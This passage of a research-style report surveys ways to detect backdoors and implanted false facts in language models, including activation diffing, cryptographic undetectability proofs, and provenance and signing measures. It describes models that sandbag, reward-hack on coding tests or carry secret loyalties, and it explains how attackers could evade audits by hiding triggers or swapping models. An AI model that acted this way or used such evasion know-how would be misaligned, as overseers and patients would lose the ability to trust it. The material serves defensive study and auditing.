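Model diffing needs the suspect's own earlier version. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, make a substitute from any suitable public model that they trust to be clean. They finetune this model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's everyday processing, but it doesn't learn a hidden behavior that none of those prompts sets off. The researchers then run new prompts through both models and score how far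 apart the activations are:

$$s(x)=\sum_{\ell}\left(1-\frac{h^{\text{copy}}_\ell(x)\cdot h^{\text{suspect}}_\ell(x)}{\lVert h^{\text{copy}}_\ell(x)\rVert\,\lVert h^{\text{suspect}}_\ell(x)\rVert}\right)$$

The score is 0 if the two lists of activations point in the same direction at every layer $\ell$, and it rises as their directions diverge. High-scoring prompts are worth investigating.

One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter didn't trigger the quotes, but they scored, on average, about six standard deviations above ordinary prompts. This is the method's main advantage, because an investigator who hasn't thought of the exact trigger may still test a prompt close to it.

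Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on each suspect model. For all eight backdoored models, the relevant groups ranked well above chance. The method also gave strong signals for a model that sandbags and for one that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Political censorship was harder to detect. Prompts on subjects sensitive in China scored about 5 standard deviations above normal for a Qwen model, but less than 1 for a DeepSeek model. The researchers wrote a few of the groups to be close to the triggers, so a general collection of prompts might work less well. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

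They also examined whether an attacker who knows about the method could hide a backdoor from it. In their one test case, the changes that weakened the signal also damaged the backdoor.

The method can't detect a behavior that appears on ordinary prompts, because the copy would learn it too. A false claim about one ALS drug may be rare enough to qualify as hidden, in which case prompts about ALS treatments could stand out even though the implant has no trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues didn't test such a claim. Their method also ranks prompts for review, so a person would still have to find the false sentence among the model's answers.

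### Detecting an edited fact

Older work covers individual facts, but only those changed by knowledge editing. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained a simple classifier to tell edited facts from original ones in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the model altered in PoisonGPT. Its inputs are the activations at the end of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens. Some editing methods make a model noticeably confident about the new ending, which reveals the edit.

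The researchers reported a score called F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged facts that really were edited, with recall $R$, the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 ranged from about 54% to 98%, depending on the editing method, the model and the set of facts, compared with about 50% for guessing. The classifier also worked on later, instruction-tuned versions of the same models, so an investigator could train it on edits made to the public original.

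To use this detector, the investigator has to supply the fact to check and know which editing method the attacker used. The study leaves facts implanted by finetuning to future work. Since SDF has become the more effective way to implant a whole story, the detector would miss the most worrying cases. It could still help someone who suspects a one-line edit to an older open model.

### What a positive result means

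A scanner that classifies most models correctly can still be wrong about most of the models it flags. Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 models on a public hub contains a covert implant, and that a scanner detects 90% of these but also flags 5% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, the scanner flags 90 of the 100 with implants and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models, or about 1.8%, contain an implant.

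In general, if a share $b$ of models is bad, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged models that are bad is

$$\frac{d\,b}{d\,b+f\,(1-b)}$$

Nobody knows $b$ for real models, and the chance that a flagged model is bad depends heavily on it. If the investigator has reason to suspect one supplier and puts the chance of tampering at 1 in 10, an alarm from the same scanner means a 67% chance that the model is bad. Lowering the false-alarm rate matters more than catching the last few bad models. With Egler and colleagues' figures of 56.2% detection and 1% false alarms, if 1 in 1,000 models were bad, about 5% of flagged models would be bad, roughly three times the share for the more sensitive scanner.

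The detector of edited facts has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its best precision was 98.6%, on a test set with equal numbers of edited and original facts. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the original facts. Checking 10,000 facts in a model with a single edit would therefore produce roughly 138 false alarms along with the one real edit.

A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. With independent scanners that have 90% detection and 5% false alarms, a second alarm would raise the chance of tampering from 1.8% to about 24%, and a third would raise it to about 85%. But the errors probably aren't independent, because a model that a hospital legitimately finetuned on neurology records could set off every scanner for the same reason.

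The work a false alarm creates depends on what the test returns. If a scanner returns only a high score for a model, someone has to start a full investigation, and this may happen thousands of times. But if an audit returns a specific sentence, such as the claim about the committee vote, a pharmacist can settle the matter by checking the public record.

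## What theory says about the limits of detection

When an audit finds nothing, either the model is clean or the auditor's tools are too weak. Better tools could settle many such cases. But since 2022, computer scientists have proved that no practical tool can detect certain backdoors, provided that the mathematical problems behind modern cryptography are as hard to solve as they seem. Most of these proofs don't extend to a false fact aimed at ordinary users.

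### The 2022 theorem

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can find a tiny change to any application, such as different last digits in the requested amount, that makes the model approve the loan.

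The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the company's model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key. If $h$ is the honest model, $\tilde h$ the backdoored one and $T$ any efficient test that outputs 1 for "backdoored", the requirement is

$$\bigl|\Pr[T(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[T(h)=1]\bigr|\le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

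where $\lambda$ sets the length of the key. The right-hand side shrinks faster than $1/\lambda$, $1/\lambda^2$ or any similar fraction as the key gets longer. An alarm from the test then means almost nothing, because an honest model would set it off about as often.

The theorem covers every classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), whatever the training method, when the auditor has black-box access. It assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. This remains true for someone who reads the weights, although the weights may reveal that the model checks for some kind of key.

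Hiding the backdoor's existence from an auditor with white-box access is harder. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this is a strictly stronger guarantee, since an auditor who has the weights can also run every black-box test. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two simple designs that start from random weights, random Fourier features and a network with a single hidden layer, and neither proof covers transformers. The dishonest trainer uses the client's data and the agreed algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof for random Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The proof for the single-layer network assumes that it is hard to find a tightly connected group of nodes hidden in a large random graph.

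### Extensions to larger models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to any training method, provided the developer then obfuscates the network. Obfuscation turns a program into an equivalent one whose workings nobody can feasibly understand. The honest models used for comparison must be obfuscated too. The language-model version also assumes a suitable way of hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. The paper describes its constructions as purely theoretical.

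In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa avoid obfuscation, which they consider far from practical. Their proof covers deep networks that take whole numbers as inputs, compress them with a fixed random matrix in the first layer, and neither stretch nor shrink differences too much in later layers. The trainer can find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. With strong enough compression, even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one. They also show that in one of the 2022 white-box backdoors, people without the key can produce misleading inputs at least as effective as the key holder's, so a backdoor can be undetectable without giving its owner any special power.

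In October 2026, researchers reported that they had built hidden functions into small models and that tests without the key did not trigger them. *Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proved limits on how likely a test prompt is to trigger a very specific edit.

How a backdoor enters the model also affects whether it can be detected. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only mark which training examples should get the malicious response. If training installs the trigger rule, it has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with the weights and equally many labeled examples could run the same training and learn it too.

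Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models recognized it in new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, the attacker's models memorized many training examples, but neither they nor the defender's models did better than chance on new lists.

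The theorem doesn't formally cover synthetic documents, which have no such labels, but it suggests that ordinary finetuning gives a supplier no cryptographic protection. However, the defender in Kaneko's setting already has examples that trigger the backdoor, and getting those is usually the difficult part.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

People wash their hands without first looking for germs, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, apply the same idea to backdoors. They illustrate it with a program $P$ that adds and subtracts but gives wrong answers for 15% of its inputs. Instead of asking for $x+y$ directly, the user picks a random number $u$ and calculates

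$$P\bigl(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\bigr)$$

For 20 + 22 with $u=7$, the program computes 20 + 7, 22 − 7 and 27 + 15, so an error planted at 20 + 22 doesn't affect the result. The user repeats this with other random values of $u$ and takes the most common answer, which makes a wrong final answer very unlikely.

The team proved that such methods, which need no access to the weights, work when the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula or have certain other regular structures. They would not correct the false vote tally in the Relyvrio example, because nobody can calculate how a committee voted on one drug from its votes on others. Asking the question in many random wordings and taking the most common answer would not help either, because the model would keep giving the same wrong numbers.

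Another approach leaves the backdoor in place and tries to recognize a trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who sees one input and must decide whether it sets off a backdoor. The attacker must be able to plant a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger. Defense is then feasible for any class of functions that a computer can efficiently learn from examples but, under cryptographic assumptions, not for the much larger class of all circuits of reasonable size. The general strategy is to predict the right answer from the model's behavior on other inputs, which again helps little with an isolated historical fact.

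Further training may not remove a hidden behavior. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but that gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot change. However, a customer who tried to teach such a model something new would notice that it learned nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that adding random noise to an input and averaging the results can neutralize small malicious changes, if the defender knows roughly how large those changes can be.

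### Whether the proofs cover implanted facts

The 2022 definition requires the inputs that trigger a backdoor to be vanishingly rare in ordinary use, because otherwise an accuracy test could distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. The Relyvrio implant doesn't meet this requirement, since the model gives the false tally to everyone who asks about the committee vote. Asking about the vote and checking the answer against the public record is therefore an efficient test.

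But the definition counts a model as detectable if *any* efficient test works, even one that no auditor would think of. An auditor who learns that somebody has tampered with a model's claims about Relyvrio can find the implant in minutes. The same tip would be useless against a cryptographic backdoor, because no number of questions about Relyvrio would produce the key. Information about a supplier's motives and customers is therefore more useful against implants than against backdoors of this kind.

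The proofs are more relevant to a false fact that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. The attacker must then get the trigger into victims' prompts, which is difficult for an outsider but easy for an operator who writes the system prompt. Auditors should therefore test the complete service that customers use, including its hidden instructions, as well as the model file.

### Reach and exposure

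An implant meant to mislead many people has to appear in ordinary use, where someone may notice it. If it affects a fraction $q$ of relevant queries, the probability that at least one of $n$ independent queries brings it out is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q=1/1{,}000$, 3,000 queries give about a 95% chance of success, the same as in the search for poisoned training documents. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that a 99% chance requires about 4,600 queries for the same $q$.

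| Share of relevant queries affected | Answers affected per million | Queries needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | about 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | about 3 million |
| Only with a secret 40-bit trigger | almost none by chance | about 3.3 trillion |

The last row assumes that each query has one chance in $2^{40}$, about 1.1 trillion, of containing the trigger. At 1,000 queries a second, the search would take more than a century.

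Banerjee uses the same trade-off to argue, fairly reassuringly, that an attacker who wants to affect more of a model's outputs has to accept a greater risk of detection. Evaluators who repeatedly ask a model about politics will notice a broad political bias. A backdoor that inserts security holes into all American code would plausibly be found in testing before release. One that reacts only to the text "var_47" is easier to hide, but it affects only code that contains that text.

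This works well for broad political slants and for habits that affect many answers. It is less reassuring about a false drug history, because the number of affected answers is a poor measure of harm. Few people ask about any one ALS drug, but a patient who does may base a treatment decision on the answer. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe a tax authority whose fraud-detection model contains a secret list of people to flag for audits. The model could be accurate for almost everyone and still seriously harm the people on the list.

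Banerjee recognizes some exceptions. The narrow reach of an obscure trigger would suit spies, who could put it into systems they have already broken into. A password that removed the safeguards from a very capable model would also be dangerous even if only one person knew it. Banerjee worries most about secret loyalties, which could combine wide reach with little exposure.

The formula also assumes that test queries resemble the ones users send. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that developers test mostly on dry roads and sell to someone who lives in a snowy region. Similarly, a general test of a medical assistant might include one ALS question in every 100,000, while an ALS clinic's patients ask almost entirely about ALS. The clinic should calculate $q$ from its own patients' questions and test the model on those.

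Srivastava proved that choosing each question in light of earlier answers has no advantage over random sampling in the worst case, where the affected inputs are scattered without any pattern. Implanted stories do have a pattern, because stray mentions of the subject give an auditor leads to follow. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduced a guided search that estimates how often a rare behavior occurs, using only prompts and replies. The search worked on 12 models, including two frontier ones, but its target was excessive use of computing resources, which a program can measure far more easily than the truth of an answer.

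### Seeing a false answer without recognizing it

The sampling formula gives the chance that a false answer appears, not that anyone recognizes it as false. If a reader recognizes each false answer with probability $r$, the chance that someone has done so after $n$ queries is

$$1-(1-qr)^n$$

Suppose again that the implant affects 1 in 1,000 relevant queries, but only 1 in 100 readers who see the false answer recognize it as false. It then takes about 300,000 relevant queries, instead of 3,000, to reach a 95% chance that at least one reader recognizes a false answer.

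On average, users receive $1/r$ false answers up to and including the first one that somebody recognizes. In this example that is 100 answers. The number doesn't depend on $q$, so a rarer implant takes longer to be recognized, but users receive just as many false answers on average by then. Encouraging users to check important answers against outside sources raises $r$, which limits the harm even when nobody knows what to test for.

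Even a reader who recognizes the error will probably mistake it for an ordinary hallucination, a risk that Sutton and colleagues also see with malicious edits. If a doctor corrects the vote count without reporting it, the implant stays in the model and can affect the next patient. Operators therefore need a way to collect such corrections and look for errors that repeatedly favor the same company.

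### Worst-case proofs and average scores

The undetectability theorems are compatible with experiments in which model diffing recovers most implanted stories. The theorems show that some backdoors evade every efficient test, whereas the detection scores in those experiments are averages over models that researchers made by ordinary finetuning, without trying to match any cryptographic construction.

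Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved a related limit without cryptography. If the variety of possible training examples is unlimited, then for any detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than chance. This holds even if the detector has access to the training data and the exact distribution of clean data. They stress that detection can still work in specific scenarios, and that any detector must rely, explicitly or implicitly, on assumptions about the attacker.

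Suppose that 99 of 100 attackers use ordinary finetuning and one uses an undetectable backdoor. A detector that catches 90% of the ordinary cases and misses the backdoor catches about 89% of all attacks, which does not contradict the theorem. If half of the attackers used the undetectable method, the same detector would catch only 45%.

The high score is useful as long as most attackers use easy, familiar methods, unlike the known cryptographic constructions. A hospital worried about a careless reseller can reasonably give the score some weight, but an intelligence agency that expects a capable opponent to study its detector should give it much less.

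The white-box theorems also concern a narrower comparison than model diffing does, in which an auditor without a trusted earlier copy tries to tell a backdoored model from one that honest training *could* have produced. A reseller who has promised an unmodified copy of a public model cannot rely on these theorems to hide a change, because cryptography cannot make a changed file identical to the original.

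## Provenance measures and disclosure rules

A customer who was promised an unmodified model can catch a dishonest reseller by comparing the files with the original. A model sold openly as finetuned has no original to match, so the customer has to rely on records of who trained it and on what data. Engineers have built tools to make these records hard to fake, and some laws now require companies to publish part of them. Most of the tools verify where a file came from but don't check whether the model's answers are true.

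### File hashes

A hash is a short number computed from a file. SHA-256, the usual method, produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size, and changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, so if a downloaded model's hash matches the one its developer published, the model is identical to the developer's file. Checking this doesn't require understanding the weights and takes minutes even for a very large model. Hugging Face displays hashes for large files, and download tools routinely use them.

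Comparing a model file's hash with a published hash detects tampering only if the published hash came from the unaltered file. Whoever uploads an altered model can post the altered file's hash beside it, so checking PoisonGPT against its own download page would have shown no mismatch. A mismatch also doesn't reveal what changed, because correcting a typo in a settings file and implanting a false drug history both produce a new hash.

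### Signed models

A digital signature ties a hash to an identity. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing AI models. A model usually consists of several files, so the format lists each file's hash and covers the list with one signature. Publishers can use their own long-lived keys or a free service called Sigstore, which issues a short-lived certificate linked to the publisher's login and records the signing in a public log.

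A valid signature proves that the key's owner signed these exact files. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, advises customers to decide first whether they trust the signer, since even a trusted signer can make a false claim. It also warns that an insider could alter the model between training and publication, and the company would then unknowingly sign the altered version. It therefore recommends signing the model at the end of training, again at publication, and after every finetuning.

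A few publishers have begun signing their models. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Google's model hub Kaggle automatically signed models under the uploader's account name. This would help against lookalike uploads, but "EleuterAI" could still have validly signed PoisonGPT under its own misspelled name.

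These signatures mostly lack information about training. When Maruseac and colleagues announced the format in June 2025, fields for training data sources were still only planned.

### The Miasma worm

An attack on ordinary software in June 2026 showed that a valid signature guarantees little about what the software contains. Someone used a compromised GitHub account to change code that the software company Red Hat publishes on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Microsoft (2026) counted more than 90 altered versions of 32 packages. They contained a worm called Miasma, which ran as soon as a developer installed a package, stole passwords and access keys, and used them to infect more packages.

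Packages on npm can carry a build attestation, a signed statement of which code repository and which automated build produced them. This is meant to expose a package that an intruder built elsewhere and uploaded with a stolen password. The attackers behind the Miasma worm instead changed the code at its source, and the project's own build system packaged and published the result, so Microsoft describes the signatures on those packages as authentic. It calls the attestations on packages that the worm infected later "forged", although the worm obtained them through Sigstore, the same service that honest publishers use.

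The package contents showed signs of tampering because the attackers had replaced a main program file but left metadata that still described the old one. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) reports that the company removed the bad versions and released no update to its affected web console during the attack. Its publishing process for that console also strips out scripts that run at installation, the kind Miasma relied on, and this safeguard does not depend on who signed the package.

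In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on another compromised npm package with valid provenance.

The same thing could happen to a medical AI supplier. If an intruder slipped the false Relyvrio documents into its training folder, the supplier's own system would train on them and sign the finished model as usual. Investigators would also have a harder time than they did with Miasma, whose code they could take apart and read.

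### Compressed copies

Many people never run the file that the developer signed. To fit a large model on an ordinary computer, someone first quantizes it, which means storing each weight in fewer bits, often about 4 instead of 16. The quantized file has a new hash and usually comes from a third party. That party can sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest quantizer's signature on a backdoored file is as valid as an honest one's.

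A customer could instead repeat the compression from the signed original and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, and found that none recorded everything needed to do this. The main gap was the software environment in which the compression ran. Small differences in how computers round numbers change the output, and GGUF has no field for recording the relevant settings.

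The problem looks fixable. For four repositories with better documentation, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details and reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly on one common type of processor. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical files on all the machines they tested and worsened perplexity, the usual measure of a model's predictions, by only 0.06%.

Checking a compressed model for suspicious differences is a poor substitute for verifying an exact match. In tests, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as normal variation, and the statistical checks missed a targeted edit. Even an exact match doesn't help if the implant was in the model before compression, because compression without tampering preserves it.

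### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its starting model, datasets and license. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, were first used to list the components of ordinary software. For detecting implants, the useful entries are the starting model, which makes model diffing possible, and the finetuning data.

Those entries are often empty. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, using what their pages disclosed. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 69. Only 39% of the models had any dataset listed. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1.9 million models, including many with very few users, and found that 7.1%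 had training datasets declared and 29.6% had a starting model declared.

A high score means that many fields have been filled in, not that the entries are accurate. A supplier that trained on the invented Relyvrio documents could enter "medical literature" and score as well as an honest one. But a signed bill commits the supplier to a specific claim, which a customer can later test against fingerprints such as the invented Dr. Elena Rodriguez.

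Some research tools produce the bill of materials automatically, so it doesn't depend on what someone types in afterward. Erfan and colleagues describe one, AIBoMGen, that records hashes of the datasets and details of the computing environment during training, then signs the result.

### Training logs

A tamper-evident log makes it hard to rewrite such a record later. Each entry includes a hash of everything before it:

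$$c_t = H(c_{t-1}\,\Vert\,e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is the new entry, for example the hashes of a batch of training data and of the resulting weights. $H$ is the hash function, and $\Vert$ means that the two pieces are joined. Changing an old entry changes every later value of $c$. Anyone outside the company who kept a recent value would notice, so the log needs outside copies. If the company has the only copy, it can recompute the whole chain.

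The log also can't show that an entry was true or complete when somebody wrote it. If an engineer trains on an extra folder of documents and never logs it, the chain is still consistent.

Public logs of this kind, such as Sigstore's, are in everyday use for signatures. Detailed logs of training are much rarer, partly because of their size. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a full record might contain the weights, data batch and random seeds at every training step, and they expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. As a rough illustration, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes, so saving them at each of a million steps would take 140 petabytes. An adapter with 0.4% as many parameters, trained for 1,000 steps, would need only about 560 gigabytes, so storage cost is a weak reason not to log a narrow finetuning run.

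### Proofs of training data

A verifier can test whether a training log is true by repeating some of the training. In a scheme that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer saves checkpoints during training. The verifier picks neighboring checkpoints at random and checks whether the declared training leads from one to the next. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) extended this to check which data a model had learned from. Its method relies on the fact that a model predicts a batch of data unusually well just after training on it. Data that the trainer declared but never used doesn't show this effect.

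*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists ways to cheat that this research tries to prevent, such as joining records of separate training runs, or secretly adding and removing data. Putting the data in a random order that the trainer can't choose defeats any trick that needs a particular sequence. But researchers have done few experiments, and a fixed random order doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) wouldn't have the second problem because it uses a fixed set of documents.

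Spot checks can miss a small addition. If a run has $N$ segments, undeclared documents affect $m$ of them, and the verifier repeats $k$ segments, the chance of hitting at least one affected segment is roughly

$$1-\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)^m$$

If 100 of 1,000 segments are affected, repeating 30 at random gives the verifier a 95% chance of including at least one affected segment. If only 5 are affected, the verifier would have to repeat about 450 for the same chance. Hardly anyone has the resources to redo nearly half of a large pretraining run, but a narrow finetuning run is short enough to repeat in full. Even then, the same rounding differences that affect compression may prevent the weights from matching exactly, so the verifier has to decide how large a difference to accept.

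The verifier also has to see the data, and a company may refuse to share patient records or documents it paid for. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes one for finetuning. The customer receives the hash of a public starting model, a description of the training program, a hash-like commitment to the dataset, and a short proof that these produced the finished weights. *VeriLoRA* (2025) does something similar for LoRA adapters.

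Such proofs have been very slow to produce. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image model with 10 million parameters, although checking the proof took 130 milliseconds. Adapters reduce the amount of training to prove, but a 70-billion-parameter model is 7,000 times larger than that image model.

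The proof shows that the supplier trained on the committed dataset, but the dataset is secret, so outsiders can't check what it contains. The proof is valid even if the dataset includes the false committee vote. The commitment becomes useful later, when a regulator or court demands the documents, because a cleaned-up dataset would not match it.

Other work tries to make verification less demanding or more open. *OVIG* (2026) takes an "optimistic" approach, in which people accept a reported training run unless a challenger finds an error. *Training Witnesses* (2026) aims to let people trust the training without trusting the trainer, and *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a training run as fully auditable. Openness is more useful than a proof about hidden data to someone looking for an implant, since false documents are much easier to recognize when people can read them.

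### Checking the model behind a service

Customers of a hosted model never receive a file to hash, but hardware attestation can give them a similar check. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to alter. The processor hashes the software and weights as they load, then signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built in. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one the supplier published.

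Attestation would expose a host that swapped the model, or one that added an adapter if the measurement includes adapters. It would not detect anything outside the measurement, such as a system prompt added by another server. The slowdown appears modest. Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured it at less than 7% for most typical language model queries on NVIDIA's H100 chips. Apple already uses attestation for its Private Cloud Compute service, where users' devices send requests only to servers running software listed in a public log. Ordinary chat services generally give users no such evidence about the weights.

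Without the host's cooperation, a customer can try a statistical test. This involves sending the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the declared model, then comparing the two sets of replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

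Here $x$ and $x'$ are replies from the service, $y$ and $y'$ are replies from the trusted copy, and the function $k$ scores how similar two replies are. The result is above zero if replies resemble others from the same source more than those from the other source. With about 10 replies per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across various alterations. In 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

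Those 11 hosts weren't necessarily dishonest, because harmless compression can also change a model's replies. A test with general prompts is likely to miss a narrow implant. An adapter trained on the Relyvrio story might leave answers about history or cooking almost unchanged, so the customer would again have to guess the subject and include questions about ALS drugs.

Related tests check whether one model descends from another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as an active research area. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test that correctly identified 80% to 90% of derived models, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were derived. Such tests can expose a supplier that hides its starting model, and an investigator can use the results to choose a reference model for diffing. They don't distinguish a clean finetune from one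 with an implant, since both descend from the same model.

### From the developer to the patient

Suppose that Meta publishes Llama 3.3 70B, and a medical software supplier finetunes it on hospital guidelines and the invented Relyvrio documents. A hosting company compresses the finetuned model and runs it for a clinic, where a patient asks about Relyvrio. Assume, optimistically, that everyone uses the best available records.

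| Stage | Available record | Where an undisclosed implant would break it | Where it would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta releases the model | Signed hashes of the original files | Someone alters the files after Meta signs them | Someone at Meta adds the implant before signing |
| The supplier finetunes it | The supplier's own signature, a dataset list and a proof of training | The supplier leaves the false documents out of the committed dataset | The supplier includes them and describes them as medical text |
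| The host compresses and runs it | A repeatable compression and hardware attestation | The host changes the weights or loads an undeclared adapter | The host faithfully runs what the supplier sent |
| The patient asks about the drug | Usually none | The patient checks the answer against the public record | The patient believes the answer |

The supplier in this example passes at every stage. Its signature is genuine, its proof of training is valid, and an honest host delivers the false committee vote to the patient as the supplier intended. The record would stop the same implant if the host had added it, because the host has no right to change the model and the altered version would not match the supplier's hash. To catch an implant added by the supplier, someone still has to read the supplier's data or check the model's claims.

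The signatures do make it easier to assign blame. Once a pharmacist discovers the error, investigators can confirm that the original Llama model lacks the claim, that the supplier's signed version contains it, and that the host changed nothing. Without the signatures, each company could plausibly blame the others.

Real chains are more complicated than this one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face go to models that have been through two or more rounds of modification. Each round needs its own record, and if one is missing, the customer cannot tell where a claim was introduced. Meta's license requires anyone who distributes a finetuned Llama model to put "Llama" at the beginning of its name, which identifies the model family but not the training documents.

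### Proposals from IAPS and Forethought

In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Banerjee and Aarne treat records as one part of a layered defense for the most advanced models. The four layers are secure infrastructure, audits of the training data, audits of the finished model, and what they call AI control, monitoring and restricting a model in use on the assumption that it may be compromised.

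Several of the infrastructure measures would make it harder for one insider to add an implant unnoticed. More than one person would have to approve any dataset change or model release. Companies would log every change to their data and regularly check the running model's hash against the approved one, ideally through hardware. They would also plant known bad samples to test whether their filters still work. Government customers could buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work.

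Their arithmetic shows why they don't rely on filters alone. They start from the 250 poisoned documents that sufficed in Souly and colleagues' experiments, about 287,000 tokens. To get that much past a filter that catches 99.9% of poison, an attacker would need to plant 287 million tokens, which is only 0.00029% of the 100 trillion tokens they assume for a very large model. The calculation applies a result about making models output gibberish to a model nearly 400 times larger than any in the experiments. It also assumes that the filter never removes good data, which makes the filter look better than it would be.

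Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that the measures would slow companies down. They propose splitting up knowledge of the filters so that no insider understands the whole system, but note that this could make the filters worse and concentrate power in the few people who do understand it. Requiring approval by two people also does little if the company's leaders want the implant. Banerjee and Aarne ask the US government to organize attack exercises, draft voluntary NIST security frameworks, set up a center for sharing threat information and fund research.

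Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026) discusses which of these protections researchers should assume. Forethought is a research organization concerned with the long-term effects of AI, and its note is mainly about secret loyalties that could help someone seize power. The note describes three situations. Under Plan A, a company prevents anyone from swapping its deployed model, audits the model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data. Plan B is the same but without the data record. Under Plan C, the company only audits its models, and the note's author suspects that the leading companies were in this situation at the time.

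Under Plan C, an attacker doesn't need to poison any data. Replacing the audited model with a separately finetuned one is probably easier, and better auditing won't catch the replacement because nobody audits it. The author would put only about 5% of additional research effort into Plan C, with 55% going to Plan B and 40% to Plan A. The research would be a contest in which defenders set their filters and audits, attackers get more and more access until they succeed, and the defenders then try to respond.

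The note rates current audits more highly than some of the evidence supports. It offers a guess that questioning a model could probably catch a secret loyalty today, but Lamerton and Roger's auditors failed to find a narrow one unless they knew whom it favored. The note's case for Plan A also applies well to implanted facts, because auditors can search the training data for false claims only if the company has kept that data.

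Both proposals involve keeping details of the filters and audits secret, since attackers could otherwise practice against them until something got through. This secrecy makes it hard for customers to judge whether the defenses work. The obvious compromise is to give independent auditors confidential access, though customers then have to trust the auditors.

### What the law requires

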